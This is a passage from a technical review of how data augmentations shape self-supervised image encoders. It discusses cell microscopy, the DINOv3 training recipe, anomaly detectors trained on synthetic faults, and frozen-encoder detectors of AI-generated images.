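In much smaller models, changing the augmentations can leave average accuracy almost the same while raising or lowering accuracy on individual classes. Bendidi, Bardes and colleagues (2023), in *No Free Lunch in Self Supervised Representation Learning*, varied the strength or probability of crops, colour changes and flips while training several kinds of encoder. They repeated each training run three or five times, depending on the dataset. With one method, small crops improved recognition of caterpillars but worsened recognition of crocodiles. The researchers suggest that small crops make the encoder rely on texture, which is distinctive in caterpillars.

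They also counted how many classes had an opposite, meaning another class whose accuracy tended to fall when the first class's accuracy rose. On CIFAR-100, changing the strength of the hue shift produced many such classes. The count is less convincing than the examples because each class is compared with 99 others, so some opposites would appear by chance.

In a different experiment, Bendidi and colleagues changed the whole set of augmentations. They trained MoCo-v2 on handwritten digits, once with padding, colour inversion, rotation and crops, and once with vertical flips, rotation, crops and random erasing. A linear probe identified the digit with 99.6% accuracy after training with the first set, but only 62.1% after training with the second. This is plausible because a vertically flipped 2 looks much like a 5, and erasing can remove the stroke that tells two digits apart.

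The encoder trained with flips and erasing still sorted the images into distinct groups, but by line thickness and the flow of the writing. The silhouette score, which measures how well groups separate without using any labels, fell from 0.87 to 0.66. Agreement between the groups and the actual digits, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, fell from 0.83 to 0.37. Someone exploring unlabelled data could easily mistake these neat groups for the categories they were looking for.

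### Cells treated with drugs

Bendidi and colleagues next used microscope images of untreated cells and cells exposed to one of three drugs that disturb their internal skeleton. Untreated cells vary a lot, and some treated cells look normal. The researchers trained MoCo-v2 without labels, automatically split its representations into two groups, and measured how well the groups matched treated and untreated cells, on the same scale from 0 to 1.

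| Training | Nocodazole | Cytochalasin B | Taxol |
|---|---|---|---|
| With random crops | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| With strong random rotations | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Two losses with different augmentations | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Ready-made ResNet-101 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.43 |

Replacing random crops with rotations raised agreement by 0.18 or more for every drug. The standard deviation over five runs was at most 0.05, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers say cropping hurts because it cuts off relevant features at the edge of a cell. However, the recipes differ in both crops and rotations, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of cropping.

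The researchers used encoders to divide the nocodazole images into four groups. An encoder trained with random crops grouped the images by the number and size of the cells. An encoder trained with crops around the central cell separated two of the drug's three visible effects, but also split the untreated cells into two groups. The researchers therefore trained an encoder with both sets of augmentations, using a separate loss for each. It separated all three effects and gave the highest agreement in the table.

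This success depended on researchers who knew what to look for. They designed the combination after inspecting how earlier encoders had grouped the nocodazole images, so the result for that drug may be somewhat optimistic. But the gains for the other two drugs were at least as large, so it is unlikely that the combination merely suited the images they had inspected.

Automatic grouping also reveals only the differences that dominate a representation, so the low scores are more worrying for someone searching for unknown effects than for someone who has labels for a known effect.

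Researchers sometimes leave out an augmentation to preserve a particular measurement. *Contextual Vision Transformers for Robust Representation Learning* (2023) describes training on cell images taken at a fixed magnification. The researchers did not use random scaling because it could make a cell's absolute size harder for the model to infer. In ordinary photographs, an object's apparent size depends mostly on its distance from the camera, so scaling removes much less information.

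### Larger collections of cell images

Newer studies use more cell images and stronger models. *Cell-DINO* (Moutakanni, Couprie and colleagues, 2025) applied DINOv2's training method to about 200,000 images from the Human Protein Atlas. Each image has four channels, which show the nucleus, two other cell structures and a protein of interest. The researchers then used the encoder's representations to predict the protein's location in the cell and which cell line (a population of cells grown in a laboratory) the image showed.

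The researchers found that blur, greyscale and solarization (which inverts bright pixels) were unnecessary for these images. They replaced colour jitter with separate random changes to the brightness and contrast of each channel, and sometimes blanked out a whole channel. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

| Augmentations besides crops and flips | Protein location | Cell line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1 | 88.5 |
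| Brightness and contrast | 63.7 | 88.7 |
| Brightness, contrast and blanked channels | 65.5 | 89.3 |

Augmentations therefore raised the score for protein location by 5.4 points but hardly affected recognition of the cell line. A masked autoencoder showed an even sharper contrast, scoring 90.6 for cell line and only 38.6 for protein location. Evaluating these encoders only on cell lines would not show how much they differ.

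The ablation has no shared setting, so the gain could come from invariance, more varied training images or feature dropout. The researchers also compared augmentations by training a classifier on labelled images, so some knowledge of the later task influenced which augmentations they chose. *Progress and new challenges in image-based profiling* (2025), a review, likewise reports that intensity changes were the most helpful augmentation in a study that used SimCLR.

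The researchers found that the encoder still represented cells differently depending on the intensity of a protein called NUSAP, even though random changes in brightness could make an encoder ignore how much of a protein a cell contains. This is encouraging, although they illustrated it with only one protein of this kind.

The encoder also kept unwanted differences between cell images from different laboratories and batches of experiments, which arise partly from staining and microscopes. Without a statistical correction for these differences, the score for predicting how a drug works fell by 28%, from 7.67 to 5.48. The researchers found no evidence that their augmentations made the models robust to such batch effects. Training with random brightness changes evidently didn't remove the traces of real changes of microscope, even though the two look rather alike.

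In *Advancing morphological profiling with self-supervised learning through comparative insights into representation learning* (2026), Abdelmoula, Albuquerque and colleagues trained several kinds of encoder on about 1.77 million cell images, covering nearly 120,000 chemical compounds. One of their tests measures how highly a search ranks images of the same compound from other batches. After correction for batch effects, augmentation raised the score of one version of DINOv2 from 37.2 to 44.3 out of 100 for compounds with at least six repeats, and from 11.8 to 15.4 for those with two.

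Without that correction, the gain was 3.4 points for compounds with many repeats and only 0.4 for those with two. The benefit of augmentation therefore depends partly on how users process the representations afterwards. The comparison includes no measure of variation between training runs, but it casts doubt on whether about a million images are enough to make augmentations unnecessary in microscopy. Neither study trained on close to 140 million cell images, so they don't contradict the finding that augmentations matter less with far more data.

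### The recipe of DINOv3 and its successors

Developers have not dropped the usual augmentations, even for models trained on far more data. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder with 6.7 billion parameters, mainly on a curated collection of 1.7 billion images. Moutakanni and Oquab, who had shown that DINOv2 could work well with cropping alone, are co-authors. Training uses two large and eight small crops from each image, and the paper refers readers to the released code for the remaining settings. According to *Growing to See* by Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026), the public recipe includes colour jitter, greyscale, blur, solarization and flips.

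DINOv3 may have kept these augmentations because they take little compute and still gave a slight advantage at 140 million images. Their growing benefit in larger models would be another reason to keep them in one this large. DINOv3 also randomly stretches or shrinks the coordinates that mark each patch's position, by a factor between 0.5 and 2, without changing the pixels. This is meant to make the encoder more robust to different resolutions, scales and image proportions.

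Siméoni and colleagues tested DINOv3 on traffic signs and logos too. They compared it with the largest DINOv2 and with Perception Encoder, which learns from images paired with text.

| Encoder | Traffic signs | Logo-2K+ | FlickrLogos-32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 78.2% | 52.9% | 83.6% |
| DINOv3 | 87.5% | 86.0% | 86.3% |
| Perception Encoder | 94.8% | 93.2% | 99.0% |

DINOv3 improved on DINOv2 by 9.3 points on traffic signs and 33 on one set of logos while keeping the standard augmentations. Its developers attribute the remaining gap to the lack of paired text, which makes it harder to learn what written characters stand for. Augmentations are therefore only one of several influences on how well an encoder reads signs, but their effect isn't negligible. In the 2024 experiments, switching from resized to plain crops changed accuracy on signs by nearly as much as moving from DINOv2 to DINOv3,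 although the comparison is rough because the models and image sizes differ.

Two 2026 papers that build on the DINO family also still alter colours or intensities, but to very different degrees. *A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder* (2026) uses mild changes to make the encoder robust to lighting. It shifts hue by at most 3% of the colour circle, so a red object stays roughly red. *Self-supervised Pretraining of Cell Segmentation Models* (2026) changes brightness and contrast and occasionally applies blur and solarization, two of the augmentations that proved unnecessary for cells in the *Cell-DINO* experiments.

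Medical encoders can also be trained with strong colour changes taken from recipes for ordinary photographs. *StainNet* (2025) trains DINO on images of stained tissue, applying colour jitter to 80% of views and turning 20% of views grey. In many of these stains, brown marks a protein and blue marks the cell nuclei, and turning a view grey removes that difference in hue. The encoder may still learn the difference from the other views, as the results with partial invariance suggest. To measure staining with a frozen encoder, a laboratory would need to check this on slides that differ in the amount of stain but otherwise look alike.

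## Anomaly detectors that find the faults their designers imagined

Unlike a laboratory that cares about staining, a factory that inspects parts often doesn't know what to test an encoder for, because the next fault may be one that nobody has seen before. Its engineers can train an anomaly detector, a model that learns from normal examples and scores how unusual each new input is. Anomaly detection is therefore a direct test of oversight, since the detector has to flag problems that nobody has labelled.

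Contrastive learning treats an augmented photograph as equivalent to the original, but many of these detectors treat it as a pretend anomaly and learn to tell the two apart. A designer who expects scratches, for example, might paste thin strips onto photographs of undamaged parts. The designer has to choose the augmentation before seeing the faults, and that choice determines which differences the detector responds to.

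In *Data Augmentation is a Hyperparameter*, Yoo, Zhao and Akoglu (2023) trace the use of artificial anomalies to the early 2000s, when researchers spread them evenly over all possible inputs. This method favours no particular fault, but images have so many dimensions that covering every possible image would take a vast number of samples. Augmentations need far fewer because they cover only the kinds of change the designer thought of.

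### Three detectors

Yoo and colleagues studied three detectors, which use an augmentation $\mathrm{aug}$ in different ways:

- A denoising autoencoder learns to undo the alteration. Training minimises $\lVert f(\mathrm{aug}(x)) - x \rVert^2$, so a network trained on flipped cars learns to turn them upright. The anomaly score of a new image is the squared difference between the image and the network's output. Without an augmentation, this is an ordinary autoencoder, which learns to copy its input.
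- An augmentation predictor learns to name the alteration, for instance which of four rotations the program applied. To score a new image, the program applies each alteration in turn. The score is high if the network fails to recognise them. This detector has no unaided version.
- DeepSAD gathers normal images around a central point $c$ and pushes altered ones away from it, by minimising $\lVert f(x)-c \rVert + 1/\lVert f(\mathrm{aug}(x))-c \rVert$. The anomaly score is the squared distance from $c$. Dropping the second term gives the unaided detector, DeepSVDD.

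In one test, the researchers trained autoencoders on photographs of the digit 6 from house numbers and used 9s as the anomalies. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a detector scores a random anomaly above a random normal image. The ordinary autoencoder copied 9s about as well as 6s, and its AUC was only 0.549. An autoencoder trained to undo rotations turned the 9s into 6s, which made the errors on 9s large and raised the AUC to 0.903. Rotation was ideal here because a 9 looks much like an upside-down 6.

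### When the augmentation matches the anomaly

The study covers 420 detection tasks. In 360 of them, one class of a dataset is normal and another is anomalous. In the other 60, the researchers made the anomalies by blanking out a patch, flipping the image upside down or inverting its colours, so they knew which augmentation matched each anomaly. The table gives the denoising autoencoder's AUC on CIFAR-10 images altered in these ways.

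| Augmentation in training | Blanked patch | Flipped image | Inverted colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanked patch | 0.974 | 0.593 | 0.654 |
| Flip | 0.771 | 0.865 | 0.772 |
| Inverted colours | 0.746 | 0.663 | 0.970 |
| Rotation, flip and shift together | 0.813 | 0.726 | 0.724 |

The matching augmentation gave the best result for every kind of anomaly, and the same was true of the other two detectors. In the paper's main illustration, the AUC for flipped images was 0.98 after training with flips and 0.67 after training with blanked patches. With the same mismatch, the augmentation predictor's AUC was 0.503, about the same as guessing.

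A poorly matched augmentation can also make a detector worse than using no augmentation. When the anomalies in Yoo and colleagues' tests were blanked patches, all three augmentations that alter a small region improved on the ordinary autoencoder, but nine of the other ten significantly reduced its accuracy. Their results are more mixed than their conclusion that the detector does better without augmentation when the match is poor. For flipped or colour-inverted images, none of the 13 augmentations significantly harmed the autoencoder, and training with flips helped it detect inverted colours.

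The size of an alteration can matter as well as its kind. The blanked patches in the test images averaged 19% of the image's width. Training with patches between 10% and 40% of the width improved detection, while patches of 60% or more made it worse than it was without augmentation.

Research on industrial defects had already found large differences between augmentations. Cut-and-paste, which copies a small patch of an image to another place in it, had a reported average AUC of 90.9 out of 100, compared with 73.1 for rotation. But in the 360 tasks where the anomalies were a different class of object or digit, rotations and flips generally worked best. To choose an augmentation, a designer therefore needs to know whether to expect defects such as scratches or entirely different objects.

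### Aeroplanes, birds and trucks

An augmentation can improve a detector on average and still make it worse at finding some anomalies. Yoo and colleagues showed this on CIFAR-10, with aeroplanes as the normal class and the other nine classes as anomalies. They compared DeepSVDD with DeepSAD trained on rotated aeroplanes. Rotation raised the average AUC and improved detection of birds, frogs and deer, but worsened detection of cars and trucks, which DeepSVDD had found easily.

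The researchers attribute this to the backgrounds. Photographs of cars and trucks usually include the ground, which already makes them easy to separate from aeroplanes. Rotated aeroplanes still have sky around them, so training with them makes the detector more likely to flag other things photographed against the sky. This explanation fits birds better than frogs or deer. The denoising autoencoder showed a similar but weaker bias. Ye, Chen and Zheng found the same problem in 2021 in detectors trained on real examples of only some kinds of anomaly.

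The following invented figures illustrate how an average can conceal the loss.

| Anomalies | AUC, unaided | AUC, with rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Cars and trucks (two classes) | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| The other seven classes | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Average over nine classes | 0.63 | 0.68 |

The average rises because AUC improves for seven classes and falls for only two. But the detector now scores a car or truck below a normal aeroplane 20% of the time instead of 10%. The average weights every class equally, whereas real faults occur at different rates. If four-fifths of the anomalies were cars and trucks, the overall AUC would fall from 0.83 to 0.77. Replacing the unaided detector because of its lower average would then reduce accuracy on the most common anomalies. Keeping both detectors would avoid much of that loss, though probably with more false alarms.

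### Choosing augmentations with the answers in view

Developers of supervised models can choose an augmentation by testing it on held-out labelled examples, but developers of unsupervised detectors are supposed to have no labelled anomalies to test on. Yoo and colleagues argue that many published successes rest on augmentations picked to suit the test anomalies, which creates an "illusion" of progress. They point out that several papers use different augmentations for different datasets without justifying the choice.

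*Constrained Contrastive Distribution Learning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection and Localisation* (2021), a paper on medical images, compares four strong augmentations by their AUC on the test set of a colonoscopy dataset and adopts permutation for those images. For another dataset it uses rotation "because it produced the largest AUC". Computing an AUC requires knowing which images are abnormal, so the result partly reflects knowledge that a user without labels wouldn't have.

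The practice extends beyond images. *Towards Automated Self-Supervised Learning for Truly Unsupervised Graph Anomaly Detection* (Li, Wang and van Leeuwen, 2025) examines methods that look for unusual members of a network, such as fraudulent accounts. These methods alter or sample parts of the network and combine several training losses, so they have many settings to choose. ANEMONE's developers, for example, used the labels to choose how to weight its two losses on each of three datasets. Li, Wang and van Leeuwen call this label leakage.

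Li and colleagues measured how much the settings matter by testing ten methods on up to ten datasets each. Depending on the method, the worst setting's AUC averaged 7% to 30% below the best setting's. A 30% drop would take an AUC from 0.90 to 0.63. Published results could therefore be greatly overstated, though these ranges don't show how far any particular result would fall if the settings were chosen fairly.

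An engineer who has seen many scratched parts has good reason to train a detector on artificial scratches. But it is misleading for a paper to present the result as evidence that the detector will find unknown faults.

### Choosing with normal images only

*CSI* (Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020) chooses an augmentation without using any anomalies. It builds on SimCLR, which works worse when it treats rotated copies of an image as positives. CSI treats them as negatives. With quarter turns, each photograph yields four versions, and the loss pushes their representations apart. Two crops of the same version still form a positive pair. The network also learns to predict each version's rotation.

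In its simplest form, CSI's detection score is the new image's similarity to the nearest training image multiplied by the length of the new image's representation. A low score marks an anomaly. With each CIFAR-10 class in turn as the normal one, CSI reached an average AUC of 94.3 out of 100, compared with 90.1 for the best earlier method. With aeroplanes as the normal class, it scored 89.9, while an earlier method that predicts rotations and shifts scored 80.4 with the same type of network. These figures combine results for all the other classes, so they don't show whether CSI also improved the detection of cars and trucks.

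Tack and colleagues choose the alteration by training an ordinary SimCLR encoder and measuring how easily its scores separate altered normal images from unaltered ones. They prefer alterations that make images look least like normal data while keeping them meaningful. In their experiments, these alterations also gave better detectors.

Yousef (2023), in *No Shifted Augmentations*, objects that this approach assumes both that the alteration really changes the normal data and that altered images are a good stand-in for the true anomalies. The first assumption can be checked with normal images alone. If rotated carpet looks just like carpet, for example, the selection test would give rotation a low score. But normal images can't show whether future faults will resemble a rotated part. The benchmarks used for CSI favour rotation because their anomalies are different kinds of object from the normal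 ones.

### Tuning on unlabelled faults

Two later methods use unlabelled data as a source of evidence about the true anomalies. One of them, *DSV* (Yoo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), addresses how to choose settings such as patch size. On photographs of carpet, changing only the size of the blanked patches moved a detector's AUC between 0.242 and 0.815. At 0.242, the detector scored undamaged carpet as more unusual than damaged carpet in about three out of four pairs.

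Ideally, the representations of the pretend anomalies would lie close to those of the true ones. Nobody knows which test images are anomalous, so DSV uses distances to the whole test set. Its first measure, discordance, is

$$L_{\text{dis}} = \frac{d(Z_{\text{normal}} \cup Z_{\text{altered}},\; Z_{\text{test}})}{d(Z_{\text{normal}},\; Z_{\text{altered}})}$$

where each $Z$ is a set of representations and $d$ is the average distance between members of two sets. The second measure, separability, is how widely the test images spread along the direction from normal to altered images, relative to the distance between those two groups. DSV trains a detector for each candidate setting and prefers low discordance and high separability. In the carpet example, very small patches left the altered images too similar to normal ones, while large patches moved them far away from everything in the test set.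 DSV picked a size in between, which gave the AUC of 0.815.

In tests on 21 industrial inspection tasks, DSV selected only the patch size, not the type of alteration. With cut-and-paste, its selections gave an average AUC of 0.884, compared with 0.788 averaged over all patch sizes and 0.862 for the best rival selection method. For blanked patches, DSV raised the AUC from 0.739 to 0.813. Cut-and-paste with randomly varying patch sizes still did better, at 0.841, so the type of alteration mattered as well as its size.

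DSV assumes that normal test images resemble normal training images, so a change of lighting in the factory could distort its results. The test set must also contain anomalies, preferably many of them. According to the paper's simplified analysis, if a share $\gamma$ of the test images is anomalous, the effect of the true match is proportional to $\gamma/2$ in the first measure and $\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)}$ in the second. These factors fall from 0.25 and 0.5 when half the images are anomalous to 0.005 and about 0.1 when 1% are. Ordinary variation between images could then easily hide the difference between a good setting and a bad one.

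DSV also has to train a separate detector for every setting. Yoo, Zhao and Akoglu (2025), in *End-to-End Augmentation Hyperparameter Tuning for Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, avoid this with ST-SSAD, which adjusts the augmentation while the detector trains. After some initial training, it repeats three steps:

1. The detector learns to separate normal images from altered ones.
2. The program computes representations of normal, altered and unlabelled images. It measures how far the unlabelled images lie from the centre of the normal group and from the centre of the altered group.
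3. It changes the augmentation's settings slightly to reduce these distances.

The third step requires an augmentation whose effect changes smoothly with its settings. ST-SSAD used rotation for digits and a soft-edged dark patch of adjustable size, shape and angle for industrial defects. With 6s as normal and 9s as anomalies, it learned to rotate images by 180° and reached an AUC of 0.944.

On 23 kinds of industrial defect, ST-SSAD's average AUC was 0.72, compared with 0.61 for an ordinary autoencoder. But the autoencoder did better on eight of the 23, including cuts in the outer insulation of cables (0.989 against 0.516). For metal contamination on carpet, ST-SSAD's AUC was 0.076, so it nearly always ranked contaminated pieces as more normal than clean ones. DeepSVDD, which used no augmentation, reached 0.739 on the same defect.

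Some of the failures come from using a dark patch. Oil stains on tiles are brighter than their surroundings, and no setting of the patch can brighten an image. Threads on carpet are too long and thin for the patch to imitate. ST-SSAD therefore relies on someone first choosing a type of alteration that can resemble the fault. Tuning was also easier because each test included only one kind of defect. If the unlabelled data contained several kinds, a single group of altered images might have to represent all of them.

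Both methods could plausibly work in a factory that can collect a batch of parts, some of them faulty, before inspecting them, but they cannot tune an augmentation to a fault that has not yet occurred.

### Looking for a gap in the scores

Li and colleagues' remedy for networks, AutoGAD, uses only the detector's own scores. For each setting, it takes the $k$ members of the network with the highest anomaly scores and compares them with the rest:

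$$T = \frac{\mu_{\text{top}} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{top}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{rest}}^2}}$$

Here $\mu$ is a group's average score and $\sigma^2$ its variance. AutoGAD picks the setting with the largest $T$, which has the widest gap between the groups relative to the spread within them. For eight of the ten methods, the chosen setting did better on average than the median one. The chosen setting's AUC was on average 2% to 14% below the best setting's, depending on the method.

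The averages again hide some bad choices. For a method called SL-GAD, the chosen setting was at most 1.2% below the best on six datasets to which researchers had added artificial anomalies. On three datasets with real anomalies, it was 9%, 16% and 39% below the best. On the last of these, a network of Facebook users, its AUC was 32% below even the median. Other methods didn't show such a clear split between artificial and real anomalies, but artificial ones may make a selection method look more reliable than it is.

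AutoGAD needs a rough estimate of how common anomalies are to set $k$. It can compare settings of one method but can't reliably choose between different methods. It also assumes that a clear gap in the scores separates the true anomalies from the rest. Li and colleagues prove that a large $T$ limits errors when the two groups are the true anomalies and the true normal members, but in practice the detector's scores determine who is in the top group. If the detector gives very high scores to a few harmless but eccentric users and low scores to the fraudsters, $T$ will be large and AutoGAD may choose that setting.

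## Recognising AI-generated images with frozen encoders

A newspaper screening for fabricated photographs has much the same difficulty as the factory, because new image generators keep appearing and their flaws differ. Many detectors of generated images use a frozen encoder and train only a small classifier on its representations. They therefore depend on augmentations that other people chose for other purposes, mostly object recognition.

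Some generated pictures contain visible mistakes, such as impossible perspective, while others look right but differ statistically from photographs. *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva, 2026) explains that many generators enlarge a smaller internal image at some stage, which can leave regular patterns in the fine detail. Suppose a generator makes every second column of pixels 1% brighter. People wouldn't notice, but a program that compares neighbouring columns would detect it. Blurring the picture or shrinking it to half its width averages neighbouring columns and erases the pattern. Changing the colours can similarly disturb traces in the relations between colour channels.

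Training an encoder to match sharp views with blurred, resized and recoloured ones does little to make it record the traces that image generators leave, so one would expect it to be poor at recognising generated images.

### Frozen CLIP and frozen DINOv3

UnivFD, a detector from 2023, put a linear classifier on frozen CLIP features. According to *Simplicity Prevails* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026), it generalised to new generators much better than networks trained from scratch. This result didn't challenge the simple prediction that models ignore whatever their augmentations vary, because CLIP's training uses few augmentations besides cropping. DINOv3 is a harder test of that prediction because its public recipe includes blur, resizing and strong colour changes.

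Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Generator Image Forgery Detection through DINOv3*, tested the largest DINOv3 model on pictures from ten recent generators, including GPT-4o, Imagen 4 and Nano Banana. In their simplest method, they averaged the model's representations of 1,000 photographs, and separately those of 1,000 pictures from one older generator, and assigned each test image to the closer average. This method requires no training and no examples from the ten generators.

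| Detector | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| UnivFD (CLIP) | 49.6% |
| Frozen CLIP, closer average | 55.9% |
| CLIP adapted with images from the older generator | 68.8% |
| Frozen DINOv3, closer average | 73.4% |
| AIDE (CLIP-based), better of two versions | 75.1% |
| Community Forensics (CLIP-based) | 75.6% |
| DINOv3, ten patches, closer average | 75.1% |
| DINOv3, ten patches, linear classifier | 87.5% |

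Huang and colleagues say that frozen DINOv3 surpasses all the detectors trained on large datasets, but in their results the untrained version only roughly equals the best of them. The version with a linear classifier is clearly ahead, with accuracy ranging from 63.8% for Ideogram 2 to 96.0% for GPT-4o. The DINOv3 in this comparison also has the advantage of size, with 7 billion parameters. With the same method, a DINOv3 closer in size to the CLIP models scored 76.7%, and the smallest scored 64.6%.

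They also present the gap between UnivFD and frozen CLIP as evidence that adapting an encoder harms it. But they list only about 1,500 trainable parameters for UnivFD, which is enough for a linear classifier but not for retraining CLIP. The gap is therefore between two methods of classifying frozen features, and these methods were also trained on images from different generators.

DINOv3 outputs a representation of each of 196 patches, a summary of the whole image and four extra vectors called registers. Linear classifiers reached 74.0% from the patches alone, 70.5% from the summary and 68.3% from the registers. To find the most useful patch positions, the researchers scored each one by taking the difference between its average feature values for real and generated images, squaring it and dividing by the sum of the two variances. This score is the square of the measure that AutoGAD applies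 to anomaly scores. The last two results in the table come from the ten highest-scoring positions. Without a trained classifier, selecting these positions added only 1.6 points to the largest model's accuracy, so the signal is evidently spread over much of the image.

### Fine or coarse detail

Huang and colleagues altered the images to find what DINOv3 uses to recognise generated ones. Keeping only the coarser half of the frequency range gave accuracy 16.2 points higher than keeping only the finer half. Replacing half of the patches with their average colour lowered accuracy by 0.1 points, while shuffling patches within small neighbourhoods lowered it by 5.6. When they removed fine detail and then shuffled all the patches, accuracy fell almost to chance. They conclude that DINOv3 relies on coarse structure that extends across the image.

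A picture with only its fine detail looks very strange, though, and an encoder might fail on it for that reason alone. Cozzolino and colleagues avoided this by working with pairs of nearly identical images. They used Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise step by step. Their procedure was as follows:

1. They took a photograph and ran the generator's steps backwards, gradually turning the photograph into noise, but stopped 40% of the way.
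2. They ran the generator forwards from there, which gave a picture that looks almost the same as the photograph.
3. They split both images into coarse and fine detail and combined the coarse part of each with the fine part of the other.
4. They gave these hybrids to detectors built on DINOv3 and MetaCLIP 2, an encoder trained on captioned images.

The detectors relied mostly on coarse detail. They still classified a hybrid as generated when its coarse detail was generated and its fine detail was real, and tended to classify it as real when the two were swapped. Replacing only the coarsest generated detail with the photograph's was enough to change the verdict. Because both images show the same scene, an odd subject or a visible mistake can't explain this result. The test covered only one version of Stable Diffusion, and only pairs in which the detector had already recognised the regenerated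 image.

These traces can survive the augmentations because blur leaves coarse detail largely intact. But neither study shows that DINOv3 has lost the fine traces, because both shrink every image to 224 pixels before encoding it, which already removes the finest detail from large images. An overseer looking for a pattern in alternate columns would have to stop shrinking the images before attributing a missed pattern to the pretraining.

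Detectors of this kind seem to miss some of the fine traces that generators leave. Stable Diffusion and similar generators use an autoencoder to compress images and restore them. Passing a real photograph through the autoencoder alone adds some of these traces without changing the scene. Zhou and colleagues' linear classifier on DINOv3 flagged between 0.4% and 7.9% of such photographs, depending on the autoencoder. DDA, a detector that adapts DINOv2 using photographs processed this way, flagged between 68.2% and 99.7%.

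Augmentation can't fully explain the low figures, because classifiers on encoders trained with captions did almost as badly, reaching at most 17.0%. Also, none of these classifiers was trained on autoencoded photographs labelled as fake. DDA's success suggests that suitable training can make an encoder from the DINO family sensitive to these traces.

### Invariance as a measuring instrument

A detector can also use an encoder's invariance directly. Choi, Lee and Lee (2025), in *Training-free Detection of AI-generated images via Cropping Robustness*, observe that cropping and resizing a photograph greatly changes the differences between neighbouring pixels, even if the crop covers nearly the whole picture. Training with such crops therefore teaches an encoder to give a stable output when fine detail changes. Because the encoder learned this mainly from real photographs, the researchers expected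 its output to be less stable for generated images, whose fine detail has different statistics.

Their detector, WaRPAD, imitates the effect of cropping without comparing crops with the whole image:

1. The program enlarges or shrinks the image to 1,344 pixels square and cuts it into 36 pieces of 224 pixels. For two of the three benchmarks it uses 896 pixels and 16 pieces.
2. It extracts the fine detail $h(x)$ of each piece $x$ with a Haar wavelet, which separates local averages from differences between neighbouring pixels.
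3. It subtracts a tenth of this detail and compares the encoder's representations of the two versions:

$$s(x) = \mathrm{sim}\big(f(x),\; f(x - 0.1\,h(x))\big)$$

4. It averages $s$ over all the pieces. A low average marks the image as generated.

This measurement depends on the encoder being only partly invariant to fine detail. If the encoder ignored fine detail completely, every image would score 1 and the detector would be useless. WaRPAD works only if the invariance holds better for photographs than for generated images. Because it runs the encoder on two versions of the input, it can also use information that a single representation doesn't contain.

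With DINOv2 as the encoder, WaRPAD's average AUC was 0.834 on Synthbuster, a benchmark with nine generators, and 0.946 and 0.934 on two other benchmarks. Applying the same comparison to whole images instead of pieces reduced the Synthbuster average to 0.636. AUC also varied by generator, from 0.999 for GLIDE to 0.422 for DALL-E 3, whose images tended to have more stable encodings than real photographs.

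The choice of encoder supports the explanation. The following AUCs are for Synthbuster, with all other settings unchanged.

| Encoder | Training task | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Match views, predict hidden patches | 0.834 |
| CLIP | Match images and captions | 0.802 |
| SwAV | Match views | 0.743 |
| DINO | Match views | 0.707 |
| MAE | Predict hidden pixels | 0.620 |
| BEiT | Predict codes for hidden patches | 0.486 |

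The masked encoders also trained on random crops, but their task didn't reward them for representing two crops alike. Cropping the training images is therefore not enough. The encoders differ in size and training data, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the training task.

The method depends heavily on how it alters the image. With most other wavelets, the AUC was close to 0.5, which Choi and colleagues attribute to DINOv2 being unstable under those changes even for real photographs. They compared the wavelets on labelled test images, which a user without known fakes couldn't do.

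WaRPAD did much worse on a newer benchmark with 34 generators. Sonoda and Srinivasan (2026), in *Efficient Zero-Shot AI-Generated Image Detection*, measured an average AUC of 0.658, and only 0.298 for Grok 2. Their own detector reverses WaRPAD's assumption. It adds fine-grained noise to an image and treats a stable representation as a sign that the image is generated. On the same benchmark, the detector scored 0.881 with a middle layer of CLIP, 0.680 with DINOv2, and only 0.502 with the smallest DINOv3. Sonoda and Srinivasan suggest that DINO encoders' training makes them too insensitive to small disturbances.

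The two detectors can both work because they alter images differently and use different layers. But an unstable representation evidently doesn't always indicate a generated image. An overseer would need examples from current generators to check whether instability indicates a generated image or a real one, and the answer may change when a new generator appears.

### Newer generators and shared images

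Detectors with trained classifiers have better results on newer generators. Cozzolino and colleagues trained linear classifiers using only photographs and Stable Diffusion 1.4 images, then tested them on ten generators. The largest DINOv3 averaged an AUC of 0.988. Its AUC rounded to 1.000 on both PixelDiT and Scale-RAE, which appeared after DINOv3 and work quite differently from Stable Diffusion. MetaCLIP 2 averaged 0.969, and an older CLIP-style encoder averaged 0.849.

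Zhou and colleagues also trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table gives the accuracy of their linear classifiers on a standard benchmark, on pictures collected from social media and online communities, and on pictures from nine recent generators.

| Encoder | Standard benchmark | Online pictures | Recent generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 96.4% | 94.0% | 86.4% |
| Perception Encoder | 93.8% | 89.9% | 89.1% |
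| SigLIP 2 | 94.5% | 82.2% | 84.3% |
| MetaCLIP 2 | 89.2% | 84.2% | 90.7% |
| DINOv2 | 85.2% | 63.6% | – |

DINOv3 led on online pictures but not on recent generators. *TAP into the Patch Tokens* (2026), which compares frozen encoders on wholly and partly generated pictures, also puts caption-trained encoders ahead, with SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder beating both DINOv2 and DINOv3. The type of classifier also matters. *Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reports that Perception Encoder scores below DINOv3 with a linear probe, although its features separate real and generated images more clearly within small neighbourhoods.

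In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the DINOv3 classifier recognised 93.0% of generated images in their original form, but only 71.2% after they had been shared on social media and 64.7% after they had been photographed or scanned from a screen or print. It correctly accepted at least 95% of real photographs in each case, so nearly all the additional errors were generated images it missed.

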